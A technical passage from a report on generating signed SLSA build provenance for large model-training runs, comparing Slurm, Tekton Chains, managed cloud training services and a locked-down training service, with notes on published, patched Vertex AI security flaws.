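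The exit status is also weak evidence. In Slurm, "COMPLETED" means that every process ended with an exit code of zero. A job that trained for 40 days could end that way, and so could one that copied in somebody else's weights and waited. If the site tracks GPU usage, the accounting data could show whether the GPUs were busy for 40 days, and the researcher's training code does not write that data. It would expose a job that only copied files, but not one that trained on the wrong data or kept the GPUs busy with pointless arithmetic.

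A training run may span several jobs. If the cluster limited jobs to seven days, the example run would need at least six, each after the first loading a checkpoint that the previous job had saved. Slurm would record each job accurately but not which checkpoint passed from one to the next. A verifier would need that link, since the last job might have started from a file that none of the earlier jobs produced.

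These gaps partly support Spoczynski and colleagues' warning that traditional job schedulers have poor observability. They were discussing older high-performance computing systems and did not test a scheduler. Slurm monitors a good deal, but mostly processor time, memory and disk traffic, which reveal little about how a model changed. Spoczynski and colleagues ran their own prototype with Kubeflow, and even there they wrote custom controllers to follow pipeline runs and artifacts.

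Neither Slurm nor Kubernetes generates signed provenance for the jobs it runs. None of the 120 fields listed in the `sacct` manual holds a signature or an output digest, and McMullan (2026) described bug fixes when announcing Slurm 26.05.3 in August. On Kubernetes, separate pipeline tools such as Tekton can provide signed provenance.

### The smallest addition that would produce provenance

The company could configure Slurm to store job scripts and environments, then run the signing service described earlier on a machine that researchers cannot use. When a job ended, the service would read its record from the database and compute digests of the script and environment. It would also collect a list of checkpoint digests that the job had written to an agreed location, since SLSA lets the tenant supply those. It would then put everything into the provenance format and sign it.

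Slurm offers two obvious triggers. One is `EpilogSlurmctld`, a script the controller runs on the head node when a job ends. SchedMD recommends that such scripts be short and not call Slurm commands, so it should only notify the signing service. If the script fails, Slurm only logs the failure, which could leave a finished job without provenance. Under SLSA's guide, assessors should ask about such cases, so the signing service should also regularly search the database for jobs it missed. The other trigger is a job-completion plugin. In SchedMD's *"scontrol show job" / SlurmctldProlog envvars equivalence*, a support engineer describes a Lua version that receives Slurm's internal record of the job.

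This addition would probably be enough for Build Level 2. The platform would generate and sign the record, and a researcher would have to break into another machine to forge it. But the record would still contain only a path to the training code.

To close that gap, administrators could use the prolog to copy the code directory to a read-only location and compute its digest. By default, Slurm runs the prolog on a node only when the first step starts there, but a setting makes it run as soon as the controller allocates the nodes. If the prolog fails, Slurm requeues the job, so training could not start without the copy. But the researcher's script could ignore the copy and run another program from the shared filesystem. To prevent this, administrators would have to stop the job from reading code from anywhere else or write the start command themselves.

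On Kubernetes, the smallest addition would be a custom controller that watches TrainJobs. When one finished, the controller would send a signing service the TrainJob, the contents of its runtime template, the image digests and exit codes from the 64 pods, and the job's list of checkpoint digests. These objects lack the researcher's name, so an admission plugin, which receives the authenticated name, would have to write it into the TrainJob. To keep the record available, the controller could also attach a finalizer, which delays an object's deletion until the marker is removed. Administrators would have to prevent researchers from removing the finalizer or editing the name.

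Kubernetes has an advantage with the training code because its admission rules can enforce the use of the pinned image described earlier, which has the code built in. The company could reject any TrainJob that names an image by tag or sets its own command. Without the rule on commands, a job could have Python run a file from any volume it can read, including the one that holds the training data.

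Once administrators of either system no longer let the researcher make these choices, something other than the scheduler has to turn the remaining settings into a job.

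## A pipeline controller as the builder

A pipeline controller is a program that runs a series of steps from a template. Its main task is to turn settings into a job. Tekton and Argo Workflows are open-source pipeline controllers for Kubernetes. The platform team can own the template, so that the researcher supplies only a code version, a dataset name and a few settings. Hosted build services for ordinary software work in much the same way.

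In Tekton, a step runs one container, a task is an ordered set of steps, and a pipeline is an ordered set of tasks. Starting a task creates a Kubernetes object called a TaskRun, and starting a pipeline creates a PipelineRun. Each TaskRun gets its own pod, which Tekton does not reuse, according to FRSCA, an open-source project that assembles a secure build system around Tekton. A pipeline for the example job might have three tasks, which fetch the code, train the model and upload the checkpoint.

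The best argument for this arrangement is that the training code never touches the signing key. Google's *Verifiable Supply Chain Metadata for Tekton* (2021) introduced Tekton Chains, a separate controller that watches pipelines and signs for them. Google said Tekton suits an outside observer because tasks declare their inputs, outputs and environment in advance, and because one central controller starts each task, which makes the whole run visible in one place. In a system where each step triggers the next, no component follows the run from beginning to end. Chains can work in a separate trust domain, with accounts and permissions that the build does not have, so an attacker who takes over a training process finds no key there. The signing launcher failed Mishaev's test on this point.

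### From a finished run to signed provenance

Tekton's *SLSA Provenance*, the project's guide to configuring Chains, gives the order of events:

1. Chains watches every TaskRun and PipelineRun in the cluster and waits for each to finish.
2. It takes a snapshot of the finished object, which holds the parameters, the steps, the container images and the times.
3. It converts the snapshot into an in-toto attestation with SLSA provenance inside.
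4. It signs the attestation with the key that the administrators configured.
5. It uploads the provenance and the signature to storage, such as a container registry, a cloud bucket or a database.

Tekton's *Chains Signed Provenance Tutorial* describes a container build, for which the signature appears within seconds. The example job would have no signed record until day 40, so if the company wanted to release or evaluate the checkpoint from day 20, that file would have no provenance.

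Red Hat, which ships Chains with OpenShift Pipelines, lists `tekton` as the default store for task records. This setting attaches the record to the TaskRun object, so deleting the object also deletes the record. The company should choose a different store for a model that may stay in use for years.

Chains keeps its private key in a Kubernetes secret in its own namespace, a section of the cluster with separate access rules. Administrators can instead use a cloud key-management service or keyless signing through Sigstore, an open-source project. In all three cases, the researcher's pods run elsewhere and cannot read the key unless someone grants them access. Cluster administrators can usually read it, so they are still part of the platform.

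Chains and the researcher's task share one credential. Chains pushes signatures to a container registry using the credentials of the service account that ran the task, so the task may also be able to write there. It could not forge a signature, but it might be able to delete one, depending on the registry's permissions. A verifier who requires provenance would then reject a good model.

Administrators should also change the default `builder.id`. Chains gives every installation the same identifier until someone sets another. Konflux, an open-source build platform that uses Tekton, currently keeps the default, according to Conforma, the policy checker that Konflux runs on its provenance. When companies keep the default, a verifier can tell their clusters apart only by the signing key.

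### How Chains learns what the run produced

Chains reads the TaskRun object and does not inspect the output files, so it identifies the files a run produced from Tekton's named results. A result is a short value that a step writes to a file and Tekton copies into the TaskRun when the task finishes. If a result's name ends in `IMAGE_DIGEST` or `ARTIFACT_OUTPUTS`, Chains takes the value as the digest of an output. In the newest format, an `ARTIFACT_OUTPUTS` result becomes a `subject` only if it carries a flag that marks it as a build artifact. Otherwise Chains records it as a by-product.

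The step's own script writes these values. Tekton's guide illustrates the format with a step called `dummy-build`, which builds nothing and prints a fixed address and digest into the result files. Chains would accept that digest like any other. The origin of each value in the provenance is therefore as follows:

| Value in the provenance | Where Chains gets it | Can the researcher's step choose it? |
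|---|---|---|
| Names and digests of the outputs | Named results | Yes |
| Source repository and commit | Named results or parameters | Yes, unless a trusted task supplies them |
| Steps, images and parameters | The TaskRun or PipelineRun object | No, though the researcher may have set them at submission |
| Start and finish times | The same object | No |
| Origin of the task or pipeline file | The same object, if administrators turn on a feature flag | No |
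| `builder.id` | Chains' configuration | No |

The first row is acceptable at every Build Level. The source commit is subject to a stricter requirement because Chains puts it in `resolvedDependencies`, which the control plane must verify at Level 3. If the researcher could rewrite the task that fetches the code, the task could report the reviewed commit and download another one. The provenance would show the altered task, but a verifier would have to check the task's definition as well as the commit to catch the substitution.

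Tekton recommends taking the commit from the output of a version-control task, so that the recorded revision is the one the pipeline fetched. This works if the researcher cannot change that task or the files it passes on.

Chains also signs container images separately from the provenance. It signs an image because a result lists it, so the signature shows only that some task in the cluster reported that digest. A verifier learns more from the provenance, which links the digest to a particular run.

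### Which Build Level this reaches

Tekton (2023) claimed SLSA Level 2 for Pipelines and Chains together. It used an older edition of SLSA, which required version control for the source and barred users from altering the provenance. Tekton met the second rule by having Chains generate and sign the provenance. It explained that results carry the output's address and digest to Chains, but did not discuss whether a user's step could put false values in them. Current Level 2 rules allow a tenant to supply the output digests, so the claim is easier to defend now than in 2023. Tekton's current overview of Chains, *Supply Chain Security*, lists formats, key types and storage options but does not claim a level. Thariq and Ekanayake (2025), in *ARGO-SLSA*, also put the limit of Chains at Level 2.

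Since before those claims, Tekton has planned a stronger safeguard for results using SPIRE, a system that issues short-lived identities to running programs. Tekton's entrypoint program, which runs each step, would get a certificate from SPIRE when the steps finished and sign the results with it. Chains would check the signature before using the values. As of August 2026, Tekton labelled the feature experimental and "not yet functional". Only the first of four phases, a client for connecting to SPIRE, was complete, and the last two were signing the results and having Chains verify them.

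Even when finished, the feature would protect results only after the step has written them. Someone with permission to edit TaskRun objects could no longer change a digest unnoticed, but the researcher's step could still write a false value, and the entrypoint program would sign it.

Konflux claims Build Level 3 with the same Chains software. Its *Inspecting provenance and attestations* bases the claim on two kinds of separation: Chains signs in a namespace apart from the build steps, and every build has its own short-lived pods. Konflux adds two controls that address the results problem. Its *Trust and security model* describes a policy that accepts only tasks from approved sources, and pipelines reference those tasks by digest. Tasks also pass intermediate files to one another as artifacts addressed by digest, so a file changed between tasks no longer matches its digest. A developer can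 then add a custom task but cannot alter what the approved tasks pass on.

Konflux's claim is a self-assessment of its own service. The different claims are compatible because a level applies to a whole installation, including its isolation and policies, and Chains is one part of that installation. The company in the example would probably reach Level 2 by installing Chains on a cluster that a platform team runs. For Level 3, it would need approved tasks for fetching the code, and it would have to control which training pods share nodes. Mishaev lists shared runners as one obstacle to Level 3, since containers on the same machine can leave traces for each other.

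### Models that people have trained this way

The fullest public example is in the `slsa_for_models` directory of Sigstore's `model-transparency` repository on GitHub. Its introduction, *SLSA for Models*, calls the project a proof of concept. The code trains an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard dataset of small images, and saves it in one of several TensorFlow or PyTorch formats.

*SLSA for Models on Google Cloud Platform* describes the Tekton version, which runs on a cluster of one to three general-purpose machines without GPUs. A pipeline of three tasks clones the repository, trains the model and uploads it. Tekton Chains signs the provenance for the whole pipeline and records it in a public log. The user downloads the model, `pytorch_model.pth`, and checks it against the attestation with one command. *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions* describes a second version, which uses a Level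 3 provenance generator on GitHub's platform.

Both versions treat training as a build, as Google proposed in 2023, and the training runs inside the pod or machine that the platform observes. Neither covers what makes the example job difficult. The project lists GPUs, TPUs and runs of several hours as future work. It also defers full support for models saved as directories, because provenance and model signing compute different hashes for a directory. This affects the example checkpoint, which has 512 separate shares.

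OMLMD, a project for storing models and their metadata in container registries, has a similar demonstration. In *Demo 3*, a Python script loads data, trains a model, computes its accuracy and pushes the result to a registry. Chains signs the model and attaches an attestation, and the user verifies both with the public key. The demonstration shows that a model can be signed and attested with the same tools as a container image. Because the script pushes its own output, the tenant supplies the digest.

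ARGO-SLSA applies the idea to Argo Workflows, which has no equivalent of Chains. Argo keeps a single object for a whole workflow, while Tekton keeps one for each task. Thariq and Ekanayake wrote a separate controller that watches this object and the pods it creates, then signs with Sigstore's tools. To avoid conflicts with Argo's own controller, the new controller stores its progress in annotations, which are free-form metadata on the objects. A verifier checks that the signing certificate belongs to the new controller's service account, so it rejects signatures made with the workflow's own account.

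The preprint evaluates the controller on K3D, a tool for running a small Kubernetes cluster inside containers. The tests started workflows in three ways, confirmed that the controller ignored workflows that had not opted in, and checked that it could resume after an interruption. The evaluation also included automated unit tests and signature verification on the output, a container image. It did not include training a model or trying to forge a record. The preprint says that the controller allows Argo to comply with SLSA but does not name a level. The abstract of the IEEE version, *ARGO-SLSA* (2025), claims Build Level 2 and better results than existing tools. The preprint's tests show that the controller works, but not that a tenant cannot tamper with its output.

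### When the pipeline only submits the job

A pipeline can also start a training job without running it. Suppose the company's training task has one step, whose container holds Slurm's client commands. The step submits the script to the 64-node cluster and checks on the job every few minutes for 40 days. When the job ends, the step reads the checkpoint digests from the store and writes them to a result. Chains then signs the provenance.

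Every statement in that provenance could be true. It would identify the submission command, the parameters, the 40-day run, and the image that contained the Slurm client, and its digests would match the checkpoint. But Chains never observed the machines that ran the 490,000 GPU-hours of training. If the researcher edited the training code on the shared filesystem on the first day, or someone replaced a checkpoint before the step read its digest, the provenance would look the same.

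SLSA does not forbid this, since even at Build Level 3 a build may call a remote execution service outside the platform's trust boundary. The rule is reasonable for a platform with many tenants, because its operator cannot vouch for every service they contact. In the example, though, the pipeline could keep its Level 3 rating even if all of the training ran on a cluster that nobody had assessed.

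The cluster is also exempt from the requirements for systems that inform the provenance, because it contributes only the output digests. If the step also copied the node list and a digest of the training code from the cluster into the provenance, the cluster would count as informing it and would probably have to meet those requirements. A company could therefore justify a high level more easily by recording less about the training. Verifiers should read the task's script before relying on the level, and treat a submission command in it as a sign that the real build runs elsewhere.

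A network restriction would expose some of these cases automatically, because a step without network access cannot submit work to another cluster. Google's 2021 post described an experimental Tekton feature that runs a step without network access, and said Chains could record which parts of a build had access. Conforma has a rule that checks for the corresponding setting in Konflux builds, but it relies on approved tasks to ensure that the build ran offline. The restriction does not suit the example job, because processes on 64 nodes have to exchange data constantly.

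The submission record still has some value. If the cluster accepted production jobs only from the pipeline's account, researchers would have to use the reviewed template, and the pipeline's provenance would show which version and settings they used. The company could then link the submission record to one from the cluster. The signing service described for Slurm would produce provenance for the training job, and the pipeline would list that provenance among its inputs. A verifier would check both records and the digests that connect them, and would have to trust both platforms.

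### Running the training inside the pipeline

The natural answer to this objection is to train in the pipeline task itself, as *SLSA for Models* does, instead of submitting the work elsewhere. Chains would then observe the pod that did the training, and the provenance would contain the real training image and command. This works well for a fine-tuning job that fits on one node, provided that an approved task fetches the code.

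The difficulty with larger jobs is that a TaskRun is a single pod, and a Kubernetes pod runs on a single node. On one node of the example cluster, the same amount of computing would take 64 times as long, or about seven years. The company would need 64 TaskRuns working together, and Tekton does little to coordinate them:

- **Starting together.** Training cannot begin until all 64 pods are running. Without an additional queueing system, some pods could hold expensive nodes while they wait for the rest.
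- **Finding each other.** Tekton passes results from one task to the next after the first has finished. Tasks that run side by side need another way to exchange addresses.
- **Recovering from failures.** If a node failed on day 12, Tekton could retry its task, but the other 63 would have lost contact with it. The whole group has to stop and resume from the same checkpoint.
- **Describing the output.** Results suit short values. The 512 checkpoint digests alone would come to about 36 KB, so one task would have to gather them into a list and report the list's digest. Verifiers would then need to check every file against the list.

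The company would also need pipeline-level provenance, which covers the whole run, because a task-level attestation omits the other tasks in its pipeline. To collect outputs reported by individual tasks, administrators would have to turn on an option that makes Chains search each task.

Training controllers such as Kubeflow Trainer already handle the first three problems. A sensible pipeline would create a TrainJob and wait for it, which brings back the submission gap inside a single cluster. Chains follows only TaskRuns and PipelineRuns, so it would not examine the 64 training pods. The gap is easier to close here than with Slurm because the TrainJob and its pods are objects in the same Kubernetes API. ARGO-SLSA added signing to an engine without changing it. A similar observer could follow the TrainJob, collect the image digest from each pod and sign with a key that researchers cannot reach.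 The observer would still have to deal with code on the shared filesystem.

Pipelines do help with a run that spans several jobs. The company could divide the 40 days into six tasks of up to seven days, each starting from the previous task's checkpoint. If each task reported the digests of the checkpoints it loaded and saved, the provenance would supply the link that Slurm's records lack. Task-level provenance would also give the team a signed record about once a week. Tekton advises against storing both task-level and pipeline-level provenance for the same artifact because two different records could confuse a verifier, so the company would have to decide which one covers the final checkpoint.

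An approved task would have to measure those digests, because the researcher's training step could report a checkpoint it never loaded. The company would then be operating Tekton, Chains, a training controller and its own observer, and its `builder.id` would have to cover the administrators of all four.

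## A managed cloud training service as the builder

A company can leave most of that machinery to a cloud provider. With a managed training service, the researcher sends a job description to the provider's API, and the provider finds the machines, starts the containers and shuts everything down at the end. Examples include Amazon's SageMaker training jobs, Google's custom training on Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning jobs. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Vertex AI became part of that platform in April 2026. Google now calls custom jobs "serverless training", though some of its pages still use the Vertex AI name.

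Of the candidates considered so far, a managed training service is the closest to a hosted build service such as GitHub Actions. Neither the researcher nor the company's administrators can log in to the provider's control plane, read its secrets or edit its database. On the company's Slurm cluster, the administrators were inside the platform's boundary, so a customer verifying the model had to trust them. On a managed service they are tenants like the researcher, although with wider permissions. The verifier has to trust the provider instead, and whether the provider deserves that trust is a separate question. A verifier who had assessed one training service could apply the result to models from every company that uses it.

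Managed training services have the same weakness as the schedulers. As far as their documentation shows, Amazon and Google keep a record of each training job but do not sign it.

### How a SageMaker job follows the build model

AWS's *DescribeTrainingJob*, the reference page for the API call that returns a job's record, lists the stages of a normal job as Starting, Pending, Downloading, Training and Uploading, which closely match SLSA's description of a build. For the example job, the researcher would name a container image, a dataset location, some hyperparameters and 64 machines with 8 GPUs each. SageMaker would wait for the machines, copy the data to their disks if the job uses that input mode, start the container on each one, and upload the model files to the customer's storage after training.

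The service therefore handles files at the start and end of the job, outside the researcher's code, and could compute digests at either point. But a job of this size might write its 1.28 TB checkpoints to storage while it trains, and the service would then handle only the files left for the final upload.

The record holds more of the request than Slurm keeps by default. It includes the command, up to 100 environment variables, up to 100 hyperparameters and between 1 and 20 data channels, each with a storage location and, if the customer sets one, a shuffling seed. It also includes the time of each change of stage. AWS bills for the time multiplied by the number of machines, so it has a commercial reason to count correctly. A 40-day run on 64 machines would come to 61,440 machine-hours. A job that only copied in somebody else's weights and stopped would show far fewer, as it would in Slurm's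 GPU accounting.

Several entries are weaker than they look:

- The image field is a piece of text, which may contain a movable tag instead of a digest.
- Each data channel gives an address, and someone could change the files at that address later.
- A hyperparameter value can have at most 2,500 characters, so a long configuration file would have to travel in the image or a data channel.
- The final metrics come from the training code.
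- The record names the role that the job runs under, but not the person who submitted it.

A data channel can also point to a shared filesystem. If the researcher kept the training code there, moving to the cloud would not stop it from changing after submission.

SageMaker's network isolation setting is practical for a job on 64 nodes, unlike Tekton's network restriction. It lets the job's machines communicate with each other but blocks all other network access from the container. SageMaker itself fetches the inputs and uploads the outputs. The job record shows whether the setting was on, so a company could refuse to release any model trained without it.

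### Fresh machines and interactive shells

SLSA Build Level 3 requires a fresh environment for every build. By default, SageMaker starts machines for each job and shuts them down afterwards, according to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon SageMaker Training Managed Warm Pools*. A customer can instead keep the machines in a "warm pool" so that the next job starts faster. AWS's *Request a warm pool quota increase* gives the default limit as zero, so a customer has to request an increase first. Matching jobs can then reuse a pool for up to 28 days, according to AWS's guide.

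This reuse is hard to trace from the job records. When a pool moves to a new job, the old job's record shows the status "Reused" and names the new job. The new job's record shows "InUse", which AWS's *WarmPoolStatus* defines only as a pool in use for that job. To find out whether the machines had run something else first, a verifier would probably have to search the records of earlier jobs.

Vertex AI has a similar option called "persistent resources", which are machines that the customer keeps running and can use for one job after another. Google Cloud's *Use Private Service Connect interface for Vertex AI Training* lists them alongside custom jobs.

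Both services also let customers open a shell inside a running job. On Vertex AI, the researcher sets the `enableWebAccess` field when creating the job. The service then generates a web address for each node, so the example job would have 64, and each address opens a shell in a browser. Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell* says that colleagues can also use these shells if they have permission to create, view and cancel jobs, which the ordinary user role includes. If the job runs under a custom service account, they also need permission to act as that account. The shell has the same credentials as the training code.

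On SageMaker, the shell runs through AWS Systems Manager, a tool for managing machines remotely. The customer can turn the shell on at the start, or change the setting while the job is downloading data or training, according to AWS's *remoteDebugConfig*. The record has a single field for this setting and no history of changes, so if a researcher turned the shell on, altered the job and turned the shell off again, the final record might not show it.

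AWS gives administrators two ways to prevent this. They can write a permission rule that lets users create and update jobs only with remote debugging off, or require network isolation, which blocks the shell. Administrators can also log the commands people type and the responses.

| Question | SageMaker training job | Vertex AI custom job |
|---|---|---|
| What does the job record contain? | Image, command, hyperparameters, environment variables, data addresses, role, machines, times, output address | Machine types, containers, service account, state, shell setting and shell addresses |
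| Does the provider sign it? | No; the record has no field for a signature or a digest | Google documents no signature |
| Are the machines fresh? | Yes by default; customers can request warm pools | Yes, unless the customer uses a persistent resource |
| What interactive access can the customer switch on? | A shell in each container, at the start or during the job | A browser shell on each node, when creating the job |

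### Is there any provenance already?

Vandendriessche and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that Google Colab, SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks have no native support for provenance tracking or supply-chain integrity. They said these services rely entirely on trust in the developer and generate no cryptographic evidence during training. They made these claims while reviewing related work and did not describe testing the services.

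SageMaker's record of a training job has no signature and no digest of any input or output, so it offers no cryptographic evidence. It does track provenance in the everyday sense. AWS's control plane fills in the start time, the number of machines and the list of stages, so the researcher cannot simply write them. The record can also link a job to an experiment and to a registered model. It provides much of the content that SLSA specifies, but in a form that outsiders cannot check.

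Colab and Kaggle are notebook services, where the user can run code one piece at a time and change it between pieces. This makes a complete list of the inputs much harder to define than for a job that someone submits once.

The missing signature matters most to people outside the company. A release gate with access to the company's AWS account can get the record directly from the AWS API. A customer or regulator usually has no such access and would receive a copy, a text file that anyone at the company could have edited.

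The company could run the signing service described for Slurm and have it read SageMaker's API instead of the Slurm database. This would probably reach Build Level 2. But the company's administrators would run the service, which would put them back inside the boundary, and the company would lose the main advantage of using an outside provider.

### What Google already signs

Cloud Build, Google's hosted build service, generates signed provenance for container images and custom operating-system images. Google Cloud's *Verify image provenance* explains how to generate it for operating-system images. The customer sets up an image pipeline, turns on a verification option and sends the output to Artifact Registry, Google's package storage service. Cloud Build then produces an attestation covering the pipeline's source code, configuration, parameters and base image. Artifact Registry stores the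 attestation with the image as an attachment, in the in-toto format that SLSA recommends.

Google stores the finished operating-system image as a "generic artifact", which is a folder of ordinary files. A model checkpoint is also a folder of files, so Google could probably reuse its existing format, storage and signing system for it.

One entry in this provenance, like Tekton's results, comes from the build step itself. The step reports which base image it used, and Cloud Build adds that value to the attestation. In Google's sample configuration, the step runs a builder image that Google publishes, so the value doesn't come from the customer's own code. A training service could do the same with checkpoint hashes reported by an approved program.

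At present the signed records stop just before training. The company could build its training image in Cloud Build and get good provenance for it. But when the researcher started a job from that image, no signed record would connect the image to the checkpoint produced 40 days later. The verifier could check how the company built the container but would have to trust the company about everything after that.

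### Managed clusters

Providers also sell managed clusters, which are easy to confuse with the per-job services. Google's is Managed Training Clusters, and Amazon's is SageMaker HyperPod. The customer gets a set of machines with a scheduler installed, can access the nodes, and submits jobs to the scheduler.

In *Announcing new capabilities in Vertex AI Training for large-scale training*, Tahilramani (2025) described Google's version as a fully managed Slurm environment that checks for slow nodes and restarts or replaces faulty ones. Google aimed it at developers who train on hundreds to thousands of accelerators, a range that includes the example job's 512 GPUs. One customer, AI Singapore, said the clusters played an important part in developing SEA-LION v4, a 27-billion-parameter model.

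As a build platform, a managed cluster is closer to the company's own Slurm cluster than to a SageMaker training job. The provider knows that it created 64 machines for this customer, but Slurm holds the record of each job, with the usual gaps. Administrators at both the provider and the customer may be able to tamper with a build, so the boundary has to include both groups. If the customer has root access to the nodes, Slurm's shared authentication key may be exposed, depending on how the provider set up the cluster.

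How the company buys capacity also affects the record. Google sells fixed reservations of up to 90 days, which would cover the whole run, and flexible capacity for up to 7 days at a time. With flexible capacity, the company would again have to link checkpoints across several jobs.

A provider that signs provenance for its per-job service should therefore use a different `builder.id` for its clusters. A verifier who sees only "SageMaker" or "Vertex AI" in that field cannot tell whether the customer could log in to the nodes as an administrator. This is a practical concern because providers steer the biggest training runs, whose provenance matters most, towards clusters.

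### Evidence on isolation

A hosted builder is only as secure as the separation between its tenants and its control plane. The best public evidence on this separation is research on Vertex AI by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks.

An older finding directly involved custom training jobs, which run whatever container the customer supplies. Unit 42 built an image that opened a remote shell when the job started. SC Media reported that the job ran as a "service agent", an account that Google manages for its own service, with far more access than the job needed. From inside the job, the researchers could read and write all storage buckets, read all tables in the BigQuery database service, and list service accounts. They also used what they found to download images from Google's internal repositories. Google fixed the flaw, according to SC Media, which doesn't explain how.

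With such permissions, a job could have overwritten another job's checkpoint. SLSA Level 3 forbids this kind of influence between builds. The finding also matters for any future signing feature, because if Google had signed model provenance with a credential that the service agent could use, the researcher's code could have signed a false record. NCNONLINE's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Identifies Security Risks in Google Cloud* describes a similar problem with default permissions on Vertex AI's service for running AI agents. In that case, Google updated its documentation, and Unit 42 recommended that customers attach their own restricted service accounts.

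A more recent flaw affected the step after training. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) showed that an outsider could replace a model while its owner uploaded it to Vertex AI's model registry. The flaw was in Google's Python SDK, which customers use to call the service. If the customer did not choose a storage bucket for the upload, the SDK generated a bucket name from the project ID and region. It then checked whether that bucket existed, but not who owned it.

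An attacker could create the bucket first, in a project of their own, and open it to every Google Cloud user. In Unit 42's test, the attack then ran as follows:

1. The victim's SDK uploaded a model file of 601 bytes to the attacker's bucket.
2. After 0.8 seconds, an automatic function in the attacker's project detected the new file.
3. After 1.4 seconds, the function had replaced it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes.
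4. After about 2.5 seconds, Google's service read the replacement.

The file was in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran inside Google's serving infrastructure and stole a credential. In the test environment, that credential gave access to models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including the full trained weights of one model.

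The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker needed only the victim's project ID, not access to the project, and that Unit 42 had seen no use of the technique in real attacks. Google has fixed the flaw. According to Unit 42, an SDK release on March 31 added random characters to the bucket name, and version 1.148.0, released on April 15, added an ownership check, although Google's March 31 notice mentions both changes. Customers should use version 1.148.0 or later.

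The attack did not touch a training job, so accurate provenance for the training would have remained accurate. Provenance could have helped, though, if the training service had recorded the model's digest and the serving system had checked it before loading the file. The timing of the digest matters because a registry that hashed the file on arrival would have recorded the attacker's version. Storing weights in a format without executable code would have prevented the credential theft, but an attacker could still have substituted different weights.

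The flaw also makes it harder to say where a cloud platform ends. Google wrote the SDK, but it runs on the customer's machine, where the customer can change it. If the SDK chooses where a model goes, a verifier has to check that choice like any other tenant input.

### What a provider would have to add

To reach Build Level 2, a provider would mostly have to repackage information it already has. SageMaker makes a good example because its record is so detailed:

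| Part of the provenance | What SageMaker has now | What AWS would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The address of the model files | A digest of each file |
| `buildType` | A documented request format | A published identifier for it |
| `externalParameters` | The customer's job request | Nothing at Level 2 |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Image name and data addresses | Digests, which are optional at Level 2 |
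| Run identifier and times | A unique job identifier, with start and end times | Nothing |
| `builder.id` | No equivalent | An identifier, with a page that explains its scope |
| Signature | None | A key that only the control plane can use |

The training code could supply the digests, but the service is better placed to compute them during the final upload.

Level 3 would take more work, much of it restricting options that customers have today. AWS could define a stricter mode of SageMaker training with its own `builder.id`. Jobs in this mode would run with network isolation, which blocks the interactive shell and stops the container from fetching code during the run. They could not use warm pools or shared filesystems. All code and data would then have to enter through the image, the data channels or the request.

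AWS would also have to replace the image tag with the digest of the image it started, and record a digest for the contents of each data channel. SLSA does not require a full list of dependencies at Level 3, but if the training code came through a data channel, a verifier who has only the channel's address and no digest cannot tell which code ran. Hashing a large dataset takes time, though the service already has to read the data to copy it to the machines.

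Google would need equivalent restrictions on browser shells and persistent resources, and could reuse Cloud Build's signing system. Both providers would have to show that a training container cannot obtain the signing service's identity, even when the customer supplies the image and runs arbitrary code in it. Because of the service-agent finding, an assessor would want the test run with a hostile container.

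## A locked-down service or attested hardware as the builder

A training service that accepts any container has to protect itself against hostile ones. AIBoMGen, the Ghent University service, avoids this by not running users' code, so a verifier has to trust the service but not the researcher. Atlas, the Intel Labs provenance system, lets a pipeline run its own code and is designed for the case where the company operating the machines may cheat. It relies on the processor to keep that company out and to report what the machine loaded.

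### A service that runs no user code

Vandendriessche and colleagues let a user submit only a model, a dataset and training settings. A job then goes through these steps:

1. An API gateway, the only way into the system, checks the user's identity and accepts the files. It offers no shell.
2. A scheduler puts the job in a queue, and a worker picks it up.
3. The worker, a container that the platform manages, downloads the inputs and trains the model with a fixed workflow. It also notes the container image, the software environment and the resources used.
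4. After training, the worker computes a SHA-256 digest of every input and output, including the dataset, the model, the metrics and the logs.
5. It puts the digests in an in-toto link, a signed file that connects the inputs of a step to its outputs.
6. It writes and signs a bill of materials, which refers to the link, in CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components.
7. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

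The forger who replaced the framework's record-writing function could not do so here. Someone could still submit the extra data file from that example, but the service would list its digest, and a verifier with a list of approved datasets would reject the model. The verifier needs that list because AIBoMGen checks a dataset's structure, so a well-formed dataset with poisoned examples passes.

This design also makes it easy to meet SLSA's requirement for complete external parameters, because the user can influence the training only through a few files and settings.

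Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the system on one machine with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card. Training took 13 seconds on average for 5 passes through the data and 231 seconds for 100. Generating the signed record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds however long training ran, which was about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. The time to generate the record depends mainly on how much data the worker has to hash. For the example job, one program reading the 1.28 TB checkpoint at 1 GB per second would need about 21 minutes, which is negligible after 40 days of training.

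Step 4 would need to change for a job of that size. Hashing the dataset after training works when the worker has its own copy. If 64 nodes read from shared storage for 40 days, someone could replace a file on day 5 and restore it on day 39, so the platform would have to hash the data as the nodes read it.

The main drawback is inflexibility. The service supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using TensorFlow. Anyone who wants another framework or a custom script must wait for the platform's operators to review and add it. The researcher in the example would need the operators' approval for every change to the training code. That may suit a fine-tuning service with a few standard recipes, but it would slow down a team still experimenting with its architecture. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept that is not ready for production. Its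 workers run separate jobs at the same time, so the tests did not cover a job that many machines share.

### Why the worker should not sign

In AIBoMGen, the worker that trains the model also signs the record, and the whole platform uses one key pair. An attacker who could use that key could forge records for every user.

AIBoMGen seems to meet SLSA's Level 3 rule on signing keys, since users have no build steps of their own that could reach the key. But users can supply a model file for Keras, TensorFlow's model-building library, and the file can contain a "Lambda layer", which may run arbitrary code when a program loads the model. The worker loads these files in a safe mode, without administrator rights and with a read-only filesystem. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might bypass these measures, and recommend checking whether TensorFlow still allows custom code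 in saved models. If it does, the attacker's code would run in the container that does the signing.

The design is therefore a reasonable basis for Level 2, but a Level 3 claim would depend on the security of a file loader. Moving the signing to a separate service would remove most of that dependence. The worker would send that service only the output digests, and the service would fill in the rest from the gateway's copy of the request. Level 3 would also require a fresh container for every job.

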